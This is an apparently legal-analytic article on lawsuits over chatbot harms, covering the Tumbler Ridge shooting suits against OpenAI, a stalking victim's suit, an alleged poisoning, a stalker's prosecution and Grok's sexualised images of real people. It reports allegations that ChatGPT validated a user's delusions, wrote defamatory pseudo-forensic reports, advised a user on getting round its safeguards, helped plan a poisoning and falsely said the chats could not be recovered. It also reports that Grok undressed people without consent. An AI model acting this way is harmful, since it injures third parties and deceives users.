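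The California Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to someone outside it. The duty arises when:

1. the therapist is treating the patient;
2. the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence;
3. the person in danger is reasonably identifiable.

The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning them, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the circumstances.

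California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985. A psychotherapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, not merely for failing to predict violence. Lawmakers amended the statute in 2013 to describe the duty as one to protect, which a therapist can meet by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that recognise no such duty.

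The need for an identifiable victim could be a serious obstacle in the Tumbler Ridge cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened a particular child. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar never even mentioned the school. The plaintiffs can argue that the police do not need a victim's name to investigate a threat, but the court in *Thompson* also rejected the parents' complaint that nobody had alerted the local police.

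### Whether a chatbot company is enough like a therapist

Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the victims, relied on the duty to protect third parties in a filing on 29 October 2026. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither the company, Altman nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. OpenAI argued that the court therefore should not hold it to the standard for therapists whose patients make credible threats, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

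The claim may survive even though OpenAI is not a licensed therapist. The court in *Tarasoff* applied a general principle about special relationships, and a later court could apply it to another kind of defendant. The 1985 statute covers only psychotherapists, but its main effect is to protect them from liability. If OpenAI is outside the statute, it does not get that protection.

The comparison could even help OpenAI. A California therapist who had heard what Van Rootselaar typed might well not be liable if Van Rootselaar never made a serious threat against an identifiable person. The plaintiffs would then be asking Corley to impose a stricter duty on a software company than the state imposes on therapists.

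The complaint of Deidre Rushlow, a teacher at the school, describes the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police as "trained threat-assessment professionals". If that description is accurate, OpenAI had people whose job was to judge how dangerous a user was, and they had made that judgement. OpenAI would then have had the knowledge and expertise that justify the duty in *Tarasoff*, so the plaintiffs can answer OpenAI without showing that ChatGPT acted as a therapist.

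It does less to establish a special relationship. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, usually meets him many times and may be able to have him confined. OpenAI's reviewers may have seen Van Rootselaar's conversations only once, among those of many other users. OpenAI's strongest control over her was the power to close her account, which it used. The plaintiffs can point out that closing an account does not restrain the person outside the chat and makes it harder for the company to see what she does next.

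Lior favours extending a limited duty to AI companies. She argues that the duty fits them better than therapists in one respect, because a therapist who warns a victim has to break a strong obligation of confidentiality, while a chatbot company's obligation is weaker. Her argument is convincing about legal obligations, but less so about what users expect. People may tell a chatbot things because they assume nobody else will read them, even if the company's terms allow others to.

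She also argues that a duty to protect would let courts apply the ordinary negligence test, whether people at a company acted reasonably on what they knew, without first deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. In its November filing, OpenAI again denied that it is.

Lior also raises several objections. Predicting violence is difficult even for therapists, and content reviewers usually have less training and less information. Many users discuss violence without intending any, so a broad duty would produce false alarms and could encourage companies to monitor everyone more closely. A duty that arises only when staff have read a chat could instead discourage monitoring, because a company could avoid the duty by not reading chats. Lior thinks courts would reject such deliberate ignorance.

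The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had already identified the shooter as dangerous, so they do not need a rule requiring it to find every dangerous user among hundreds of millions. A narrow duty could apply only where trained staff had read the conversations and concluded that the threat was credible. Even a duty this narrow might lead companies to stop looking for dangerous users.

Lior would go further than this narrow rule. She discusses *Gavalas v. Google* (2026), a father's suit over his son's suicide after conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but nobody restricted it. Lior argues that the repeated flags could support a duty to protect. But an automated flag does not prove that anyone read the conversation. Holding a company to a therapist's duty is easier to justify when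 an employee has assessed the danger.

**A duty without a special relationship.** The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff* for all their claims. The general rule protects people who merely fail to prevent harm, but someone whose own conduct makes another person more dangerous ordinarily has a duty to take care. If ChatGPT strengthened Van Rootselaar's intentions or helped her prepare, OpenAI contributed to the danger through its software's design. The claim about GPT-4o's design relies on this argument. For that claim, the plaintiffs wouldn't need to prove that anyone read the chats, but they would need to prove that ChatGPT's replies affected what she did.

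The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a protective task when it began reviewing accounts for threats of violence. This is a better basis for a duty than the mission statement Vandana Joshi relies on, because it concerns something OpenAI did. But the people of Tumbler Ridge could hardly have relied on a review they knew nothing about, so the plaintiffs would probably have to show that the review made the danger worse.

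OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. As in Joshi's suit, that defence is much weaker against a claim that the company failed to act, in this case by not calling the police.

### Whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack

Even if OpenAI had a duty to report Van Rootselaar, the plaintiffs must prove that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. This is uncertain, as *Tarasoff* shows, because the clinicians in that case told the police about Poddar and the police let him go.

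The plaintiffs have one large advantage over Joshi, which is that OpenAI had almost eight months to report Van Rootselaar, whereas it may have had only a couple of hours to report Ikner. The RCMP could have visited her, spoken to her family and checked whether she had access to guns. It is less clear what they could have done if she had denied everything, or whether the effect of any intervention would have lasted until February.

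In its September motions, OpenAI pointed to local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools in British Columbia. The company seems likely to argue that other people had better opportunities to stop the shooter. One more report might have changed little if the police or her doctors already knew she was dangerous, but the chats could have given them a reason to act if they did not know about her interest in attacks.

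A police referral might also have been good for Van Rootselaar. She died in the attack, and an intervention that saved her victims would probably have saved her too. She would presumably have regarded a referral as a betrayal, so it would not have been faithful service in the sense of following her instructions. The bystanders' interests therefore conflicted with what she wanted from ChatGPT, but not clearly with her welfare.

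### California or British Columbia

OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases, and in early September it asked Corley to dismiss them. It argued that the victims, police officers, doctors and school officials are all in the province, where a California court cannot compel evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It also argued that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based in the state, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

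The request relies on the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, which lets an American court decline a case that a foreign court is much better placed to hear. The foreign court must be available and able to provide a reasonable remedy. If it is, the judge compares the two places, considering where the witnesses and documents are and each government's interest in the dispute.

According to Capriel (2026), British Columbia replied in November that the most important evidence (the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records) is in the United States. Each side is partly right, because the evidence of what OpenAI knew and who decided not to call the police is largely in California, while the evidence of what the police would have done with a report is in Canada.

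Precedent is also divided. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court sent a case about a Scottish plane crash to Scotland, and held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local plaintiff's. But in *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), a federal appeals court revived a suit by Peruvian villagers against an oil company in Los Angeles, where it was based. A company has more difficulty arguing that a court is inconvenient when the court is in its home city.

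The province's own decision to sue in California weakens OpenAI's argument about British Columbia's interests. In February, the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT. The commissioner opened an investigation in June after OpenAI failed to comply, and in September ordered it to produce the records. OpenAI then challenged the order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is entitled to contest the order and still prefer a Canadian trial, but the challenge makes its concern about access to evidence less persuasive.

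Money is probably part of the dispute. Engadget notes that suing in California could bring the families larger payments. Canada's Supreme Court has limited damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and the limit is now more than C$400,000 after inflation adjustments. British Columbia has also traditionally compensated bereaved relatives for financial loss but not for grief, so the parents of a child who died can recover very little. Under *Piper*, though, smaller damages abroad are not usually a reason to keep a case in the United States.

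The choice of court could affect which law applies as well as the damages. *Tarasoff* does not bind Canadian courts. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed disclosure of confidential information that revealed a clear, serious and imminent danger to the public, but did not decide whether anyone had a duty to disclose it. Litigating in Canada could also hurt OpenAI, because a Canadian court would not apply the First Amendment. Even if Corley keeps the cases, she may have to consider Canadian law, because a California court can apply the law of the place where an injury happened.

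She was due to hear the motion on 17 December 2026.

### The order to unseal the chat logs

OpenAI had asked Corley to keep the full chat history secret, mainly because publishing it might interfere with the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed removing only sensitive passages.

Corley refused most of OpenAI's request on 3 December. American courts presume that the public can see their records, and she found that the defendants had not "met their burden" of showing compelling reasons for secrecy. She called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the communications, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

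She rejected three arguments from OpenAI. On the police investigation, she noted that no Canadian authority had asked her to seal anything. The RCMP knew about the request and took no position, and the province opposed it. She found the reference to British Columbia's privacy law too vague, and observed that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest, although the motions had been pending for at least a month.

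The company's remaining argument relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when companies can disclose electronic messages they hold. Corley said OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This could matter later in the case because the Act allows disclosure in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury, and OpenAI might have used the Act to explain why its referral threshold required an imminent risk. Corley's ruling makes that explanation harder to support, though she was deciding only whether to seal documents.

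The judge allowed narrow redactions of instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and of one name in the province's complaint. She refused to remove what the plaintiffs called "potential minor sexual content". She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". This issue includes an allegation that ChatGPT answered her requests for violent sexual fantasies.

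This description makes the cases partly about how ChatGPT treated its user. If it had information that she was young and unwell and gave her violent material anyway, it failed her before she harmed anyone else. The complaint that OpenAI did not call the police is separate, and concerns what the company owed to other people. An investigator could have protected them even if ChatGPT's answers to her had stayed the same. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* describes the September allegation that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding its safeguards. But if it had refused, a second review might have been more likely.

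Corley ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly by 8 December, with only the permitted redactions. For the complete chat logs, which are in a separate exhibit, she gave the two sides seven days to discuss which passages to remove and another fourteen to submit a joint motion, according to Infobae, so the logs were unlikely to become public before late December.

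## A stalking victim and a husband sue OpenAI

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI closed a dangerous user's account without telling anyone. Jane Doe, a San Francisco woman, says OpenAI closed her stalker's account and restored it the next day. When she reported him herself eleven weeks later, she received only one reply.

Her version of events is in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 9 April. Her lawyers wrote it without seeing his chat logs.

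### The former boyfriend's beliefs

The complaint does not name the man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. He became infatuated with ChatGPT after using it to talk through his 2024 breakup with Doe, according to a TechCrunch report that Dupré cites in *Stalker's Best Friend*. After months of heavy use, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

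According to the complaint, GPT-4o called his work a "remarkable breakthrough". When nobody in medicine took him seriously, it allegedly told him that he had attracted the attention of powerful forces and that helicopters near his home were surveillance.

In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied by email that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". The complaint presents this as the chatbot's assessment, but its only evidence is his own description.

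In the same email, he wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and had changed its answer only after thousands of hours of input. The complaint does not discuss this. If it is true, the chatbot at first disagreed with him about his health and began to agree because he persisted, although he may have been describing an older model. His account fits OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations better than it fits the complaint's opening claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no".

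ChatGPT allegedly became more negative about Doe over time, first telling the user that she had misread his behaviour and later describing her attempts to get him help as manipulation. In the Soelberg chats, it also allegedly portrayed a relative as an enemy.

### The reports about Doe

ChatGPT allegedly wrote dozens of psychological reports on Doe. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another was presented as a forensic assessment of her across twelve kinds of behaviour. Several cited a made-up referencing style using the name of the American Psychological Association. One described her worry about his health as "weaponized concern".

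He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. He also faked her work email address, contacted her former employers and disclosed private medical information, but the complaint does not say that ChatGPT had any part in those acts.

In the shooting cases, ChatGPT's words allegedly influenced or informed someone who then used a gun. Doe says the words themselves injured her once her former partner sent them to people she knew, which makes the chatbot's contribution easier to prove. OpenAI can reply that bitter former partners have always written cruel letters. Doe answers that ChatGPT let him produce long, official-looking reports faster than he could have written them. Some readers may have concluded that he was unwell, but the reports would have humiliated her anyway.

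This part of her case does not depend on his delusions. A sane and vindictive man could have asked for the same reports, and they would have harmed her just as much. ChatGPT faithfully followed the user's instructions when it wrote them, but it served his welfare badly, because he needed treatment and instead read in the reports that she was the one with the problem.

### The flag, the restored account and Doe's notice

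Doe learned how OpenAI had handled his account because he blind-copied her on his emails to the company. The table is based on her court papers, except for the date of the final suspension, 8 April, which comes from OpenAI.

| Date | What reached OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Its own automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons", then the user's appeal | Closed the account and rejected the appeal the same day |
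| 29 August 2025 | Nothing new, as far as Doe knows | Restored the account and apologised |
| By 31 August 2025 | Emails from the user demanding his paid subscription, one with a link to a report naming Doe | Offered help with logging in |
| 13 November 2025 | Doe's notice, which identified him as her stalker | Replied the next day that it was reviewing the information |
| 8 April 2026 | A demand from Doe's lawyers | Suspended the account on 8 or 9 April |

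The complaint alleges that a human member of the safety team reviewed the account and decided that closing it had been a mistake. It also alleges that the account at the time contained chats naming people he was stalking, and conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". OpenAI's email to him said only that "we" had made the decision, not who had reviewed the account or what they had read.

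The two titles come from a screenshot he sent Doe around 25 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The list could include older conversations, but the screenshot does not show that these two existed when the reviewer looked. Elsewhere, the complaint cites the same titles as evidence that he was getting worse after the account came back.

One title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", probably has a less sinister explanation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women starves the fetus of oxygen. Volokh calls this guesswork, but the complaint supports him with a list of papers that the man sent to OpenAI, including one on fetal asphyxiation from maternal sleep apnea and another on 400 million such cases a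 night.

The weapons flag may therefore have been a false alarm, since writing about death on that scale could conceivably trigger an automated filter. If so, the reviewer was right to withdraw it. OpenAI's email said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, so Doe's lawyers strain its wording when they argue that the company withdrew the penalty but not the finding. The user's later arrest over bomb threats does not prove the flag correct, because people can make such threats without seeking help to build anything. Whatever caused the flag, the reviewer's decision would still be hard to defend if the chats named people he was stalking.

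After getting the account back, the man wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety team to demand his paid subscription. One email linked to the report that scored Doe by name. OpenAI replied on 31 August, asking him to check that he was logged into the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. He answered that it was a matter of "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. According to the complaint, OpenAI restored the subscription and did not intervene.

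Doe's own notice is much stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew. She gave the man's name and email address, described the reports, said he had been using ChatGPT against her for seven months, and asked for a permanent ban. A support employee called her message "extremely serious and troubling". Doe cannot know what OpenAI did internally after that, but her lawyers say the account remained active and unrestricted until they intervened in April.

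Over the next eight weeks he left her threatening voicemails and sent a text asking who was going to kill her. On 31 December he had ChatGPT convert a sentence into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and numbers. The sentence said that she had disappeared and might not be alive. He sent the encoded version to Doe and her family with instructions for decoding it. The complaint says early on that ChatGPT "encouraged" his death threats, but it quotes no such encouragement, and the one example it documents is the Base64 conversion.

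Police arrested him in January 2026. He faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial. A separate warrant accused him of stalking and electronic harassment, both misdemeanours.

### OpenAI's response and the emergency order

On 8 April the criminal court ordered the man's release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. The felony case also ended, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), so no jury considered the charges.

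OpenAI said it was reviewing the suit and had suspended the relevant accounts. It also said it had been improving ChatGPT's response to signs of mental distress and had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). That date is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe received in November, unless OpenAI was referring to the man's imminent release. Doe's lawyers say OpenAI agreed to the suspension only on 9 April, after they announced they were going to court.

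Doe asked the court to make OpenAI:

- keep the man off ChatGPT and stop him from opening new accounts;
- tell her if he tried to return;
- alert the police and anyone else his chats showed to be in danger;
- preserve his chat logs and give her a copy.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Press reports of the hearing do not mention an order to warn anyone else.

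The order for the logs could matter more to the lawsuit than the lock. Doe's lawyers were due to receive her stalker's chats eight days after she sued, and could then check whether the chats named her and what the reviewer could have seen. Adams's estate, by contrast, complained that OpenAI had withheld Soelberg's full history. No later ruling in Doe's case appears to have been reported, and Edelson PC's 27 May summary of its cases mentions none.

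At the hearing OpenAI argued that locking the account might violate the man's right to free speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social media. The Volokh Conspiracy took the objection seriously, partly because the man was not a party to the case and nobody heard his side. Volokh compared the order to one requiring Google to cut off someone's Gmail. He also noted that OpenAI could choose to close the account without raising a constitutional problem. The objection therefore does little to excuse OpenAI's decision in August, when it was under no court order.

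### Whether an account can be negligently entrusted

The first claim in Doe's complaint is negligent entrustment. In the standard example, a man lends his car to a friend he knows drives drunk, and the friend runs somebody over. The victim can sue the lender as well as the driver, because lending the car was itself careless. The plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied something and knew or should have known the recipient was likely to use it dangerously, and that this use caused the injury.

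Courts have applied negligent entrustment to other things, including the rifle sold to a drunk man in *Kitchen v. K-Mart*. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Vermont's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a woman who had only paid for a relative's car, knowing the relative was an unfit driver.

The theory gives Doe an advantage over the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who have to establish a duty to warn before they can blame OpenAI for not calling the police. Doe can argue that OpenAI acted dangerously by restoring the user's account, a claim that doesn't require a special relationship like the one between a therapist and a patient.

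It is less clear that the doctrine covers a ChatGPT account. The doctrine developed around physical objects, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. An account is only permission to use software that stays on the company's computers. But this also gives OpenAI more control than a car owner has, because it could end a user's access at any moment, while the owner may be unable to stop a friend who has borrowed the car and driven off. If the doctrine exists because people should be careful about what they give to dangerous people, the lack of a physical object seems a poor reason to exclude accounts.

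A bigger obstacle is the type of injury. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, describes the rule in terms of physical harm, but Doe is suing over emotional distress, damage to her reputation and lost business. That may be why her lawyers relied on ordinary negligence in the emergency application, citing *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), which recognises a duty not to expose someone to unreasonable danger from a third person's foreseeable conduct.

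She also has to prove what OpenAI knew. A lender generally doesn't have to investigate every borrower. In *Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car* (2010), a California appeal court held that a rental company could accept a customer's valid licence without searching his driving record. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would not have to vet each new user, but it could not ignore what it had already learned.

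The knowledge should also concern the kind of danger that led to the harm. Someone who suspects a friend of smuggling doesn't therefore know that he drives drunk, and a weapons flag is little evidence of whether a man will harass his former girlfriend. The emails of late August were more relevant, because one linked to the report about Doe. Only Doe's notice in November clearly informed OpenAI of what the user was doing and to whom.

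This creates a timing problem for Doe. The reports are ChatGPT's best-documented contribution, but Doe says the user had been using the chatbot against her for seven months before she told OpenAI. The worst threats came after that, and he made most of them by phone. Doe alleges that he kept generating reports, but the only specific use of ChatGPT dated after her notice in the complaint is the encoded message. She can argue that further chats sustained the hostility behind the voicemails, and the chat logs may support this.

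OpenAI could also argue that he would have found the same service elsewhere. That argument doesn't much help someone who lends a car to a drunk, since a court is unlikely to be persuaded that another friend would have lent him one. But Doe must still show that the injury would probably not have happened if OpenAI had acted properly. This looks impossible for the encoded message, because free websites do the same conversion. It is uncertain for the reports, because another chatbot company would have known nothing about him, and he might have opened a second ChatGPT account, as Jesse Van Rootselaar did.

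Doe's best answer relies on the user's own email. If ChatGPT endorsed him only after thousands of hours, another chatbot would not have agreed with him immediately, and starting again might have slowed him down or raised some doubt. The complaint also says that OpenAI's apology, which he could not have got from a competitor, confirmed his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong.

### James Gates's suit over an alleged poisoning

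James Gates says that his estranged wife, Cheryl, poisoned him in 2025 with ChatGPT's help. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in November 2026, represented by Tech Justice Law and Norman, Judkins & Couch. His nine claims include negligent design, negligent failure to warn and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to CBS News. Nothing reported so far suggests that OpenAI knew about Cheryl Gates before her husband fell ill, so a negligent entrustment claim would fit his case poorly.

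She worked as a paediatric occupational therapist and used ChatGPT for her job and to plan her children's activities. Later she began to confide in it about her marriage. James Gates said in a statement that she did not fit the usual picture of a vulnerable user.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises the accusations that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and that it then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it.

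On the first, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as an "echo chamber" for her mistrust and invented reasons for her to fear him. Inventing reasons would be worse than agreeing with hers, and as with Soelberg's printer, the full conversations should show who raised each suspicion. But "delusions" is the husband's word for his wife's view of him, and he is not neutral. The couple were discussing divorce, when fears about money are common and sometimes justified. He will have to prove both that her fears were false and that ChatGPT encouraged them.

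The alleged plan is a separate wrong, because a wife with an accurate view of her husband could also ask for help in killing him, and the help would be just as dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes screenshots of her questions, which are included in the complaint. She told ChatGPT that she was protecting herself because her husband might try to poison her. ChatGPT replied to one question that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

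Some of her questions would be reasonable from a person who feared being poisoned, but not those about escaping detection, since a potential victim would want the crime discovered. She also allegedly asked whether OpenAI or a court could recover her chats, and Tom's Guide reports that ChatGPT wrongly told her they could not.

The two accusations may be connected. If ChatGPT had already agreed for weeks that her husband was a threat, her claim of self-defence would have fitted the rest of the conversation, so its failure to question her beliefs could have made it less likely to refuse her later requests. Failing to question her beliefs would be a single-principal failure, while allegedly giving her what she asked for at her husband's expense would be a multi-principal one.

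The dates will matter to causation because any advice she received after he became violently ill on 10 July 2025 cannot have caused that illness. Press accounts date the conversations only to the summer and autumn of that year.

Prosecutors charged Cheryl Gates with attempted murder and food contamination, then dropped both charges in April 2026 because they lacked evidence. No court has decided whether anyone poisoned James Gates. Her lawyer did not respond to questions about the civil suit. Tom's Guide counts the case as the tenth in which people have accused ChatGPT of abetting a murder or attempted murder.

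The prosecutors may not have had the chats. James Gates says he could not make sense of his wife's actions for almost a year before he read her logs. He had found an incriminating note in her handwriting in September 2025, so he may well have read the logs after April. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to law enforcement, but it gave no dates in its statement. The logs could persuade a civil jury that the poisoning happened, even though prosecutors doubted they could prove it.

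### The prosecution of Brett Dadig

Brett Michael Dadig, an aspiring influencer from near Pittsburgh, stalked women he met at gyms. Federal prosecutors first charged him in November 2025. On 2 December, a grand jury indicted him as the sole defendant on fourteen counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania (*Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*, 2025). He pleaded guilty to eleven counts on 19 March 2026, the office announced (*Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). No sentence appears to have been reported.

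The indictment described ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend". According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, the indictment said the chatbot encouraged him to continue his abusive podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms to find women. CBS News reported in *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer indicted for stalking and harassing 11 women* that he also said ChatGPT had told him God's plan was for him to build a platform and stand out.

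Much of this seems to come from Dadig himself. Futurism's *Partner In Crime* says that he talked about ChatGPT's role on his podcast, and Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* describes the encouragement as Dadig's claim. Court Watch's headline is more definite. A man who blames a chatbot for his crimes has an obvious motive to exaggerate, and Dadig may also have read approval into fairly neutral replies.

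Even if he quoted ChatGPT accurately, its advice to keep podcasting and to meet someone at the gym was ordinary, and many people could follow it without anyone coming to harm. It would be reckless only if he had told the chatbot that he was threatening women at the gym, and the published accounts do not show what he told it.

FindLaw points out that OpenAI was neither a defendant nor accused of wrongdoing. The government did not need to accuse it, because federal stalking law requires an intent to harass, intimidate or injure, and Dadig's intent was enough to convict him regardless of what encouraged him. His plea also meant that no jury had to examine what ChatGPT had told him.

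A court would have to examine it if one of the women sued. If Edelson PC is right that Doe's case is the first over AI-assisted stalking, apparently none of them had sued OpenAI before she did. A woman who sued now could use his guilty plea as strong evidence that he stalked her. She would still need the chats, and unless someone had reported him to OpenAI, she would lack the kind of evidence that is strongest in Doe's case, an email telling the company who the user was and what he was doing.

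## Sexualised images of other people made with Grok

Jane Doe's former boyfriend asked ChatGPT for reports about her and then sent them out himself. Around the turn of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that Grok would do both jobs. They asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs, and it posted the altered pictures in public. (Grok's maker, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July.)

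### How the pictures spread

Grok has its own account on X. If a user tags @grok under somebody's photograph and asks for a change, the account posts the altered picture as a public reply, where friends and colleagues of the person pictured may see it. Paying subscribers could do this before xAI opened the feature to every X user on 24 December 2025, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of people shown in the pictures.

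Many of the early requests were for bikinis. In the first week of January, the pictures became more explicit, with transparent clothing and sexual poses. At first, Musk joined in by reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 8 January it limited image editing on X to paying subscribers, and Grok began answering other users with a link to the subscription page. The complaint says that xAI was now charging for what it had been giving away, and that requests "did not slow down". It cites researchers who estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 such pictures an hour on 9 January. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, has published an estimate for the preceding days that works out at more than 11,000 sexualised images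 an hour. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, but together they suggest that output fell steeply, whatever happened to requests.

On 14 January xAI said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing on X. The complaint says the restriction worked in some countries, including Britain, but changed nothing in the United States. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that month, and some national bans ended after xAI added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

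### Two estimates of scale

The New York Times and CCDH each estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days, from 29 December |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Method | A review of the posts, with a deliberately conservative estimate | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 randomly chosen images, scaled up to the total |
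| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children |

CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In a sample this large, chance could shift that share by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only about a hundred images, and chance could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction.

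The total depends far more on what CCDH counted as sexualised than on chance. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so a picture of Musk in a bikini would count. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or try to find out who had consented. Some of the three million pictures may show people who asked for them, or people who don't exist. Neither estimate gives the number of victims, although even a small fraction of either total would be a very large number of people.

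### Ashley St. Clair's suit

Ashley St. Clair, a 27-year-old political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, according to her lawyers, C.A. Goldberg. The case moved to federal court almost at once.

She alleges that Grok produced "countless" sexualised pictures of her at users' requests, and kept doing so after she publicly told it she did not consent. One request allegedly used a photograph of her at fourteen, fully dressed. She argues that Grok is a public nuisance and unreasonably dangerous as designed, and is seeking compensation for emotional distress and loss of privacy.

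Delouya's *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* (2026) quotes Musk as writing on X that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The Associated Press report in Newsday says that the altered photograph showed the plaintiff at fourteen in a bikini, so his statement and her allegation could both be true.

St. Clair had an X account and had written to Grok, though only to object. She is still a third-party plaintiff because her claim concerns pictures that other people requested, not her own use of Grok. But her account gave xAI an argument that it could not have made against someone without one.

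On the day she filed, xAI sued her in Texas for $75,000. It said she had broken the terms of service she had accepted by suing in New York, because they required her to bring "any disputes" with the company in Tarrant County, Texas. xAI may have chosen that figure because federal courts hear most disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake.

St. Clair responds that the terms do not apply because she is not suing over her own use of the service, according to Fortune (2026). Her lawyers told The Independent that they had notified xAI, as New York law required, that she would seek an emergency order, and that xAI had then rushed to sue.

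The wording favours xAI, since "any disputes" is not limited to disputes about using an account. The US Supreme Court also held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that judges should enforce a valid clause of this kind in all but exceptional cases. Her objection is more persuasive as a matter of fairness. People who open an account to read the news would hardly expect this to determine where they can sue over what a stranger might do to their photographs. In 2024 Disney argued that a widower had to arbitrate his claim over his wife's death after a restaurant meal because he had once signed up for its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after public ridicule.

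xAI has had the better of the dispute so far:

- In January, the New York federal court refused St. Clair an emergency order against xAI and asked why the case should not go to Texas (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026)).
- By July the court had decided to transfer it. The judge would not delay the move while she asked a federal appeals court to intervene, because he thought she was unlikely to succeed there (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026)).
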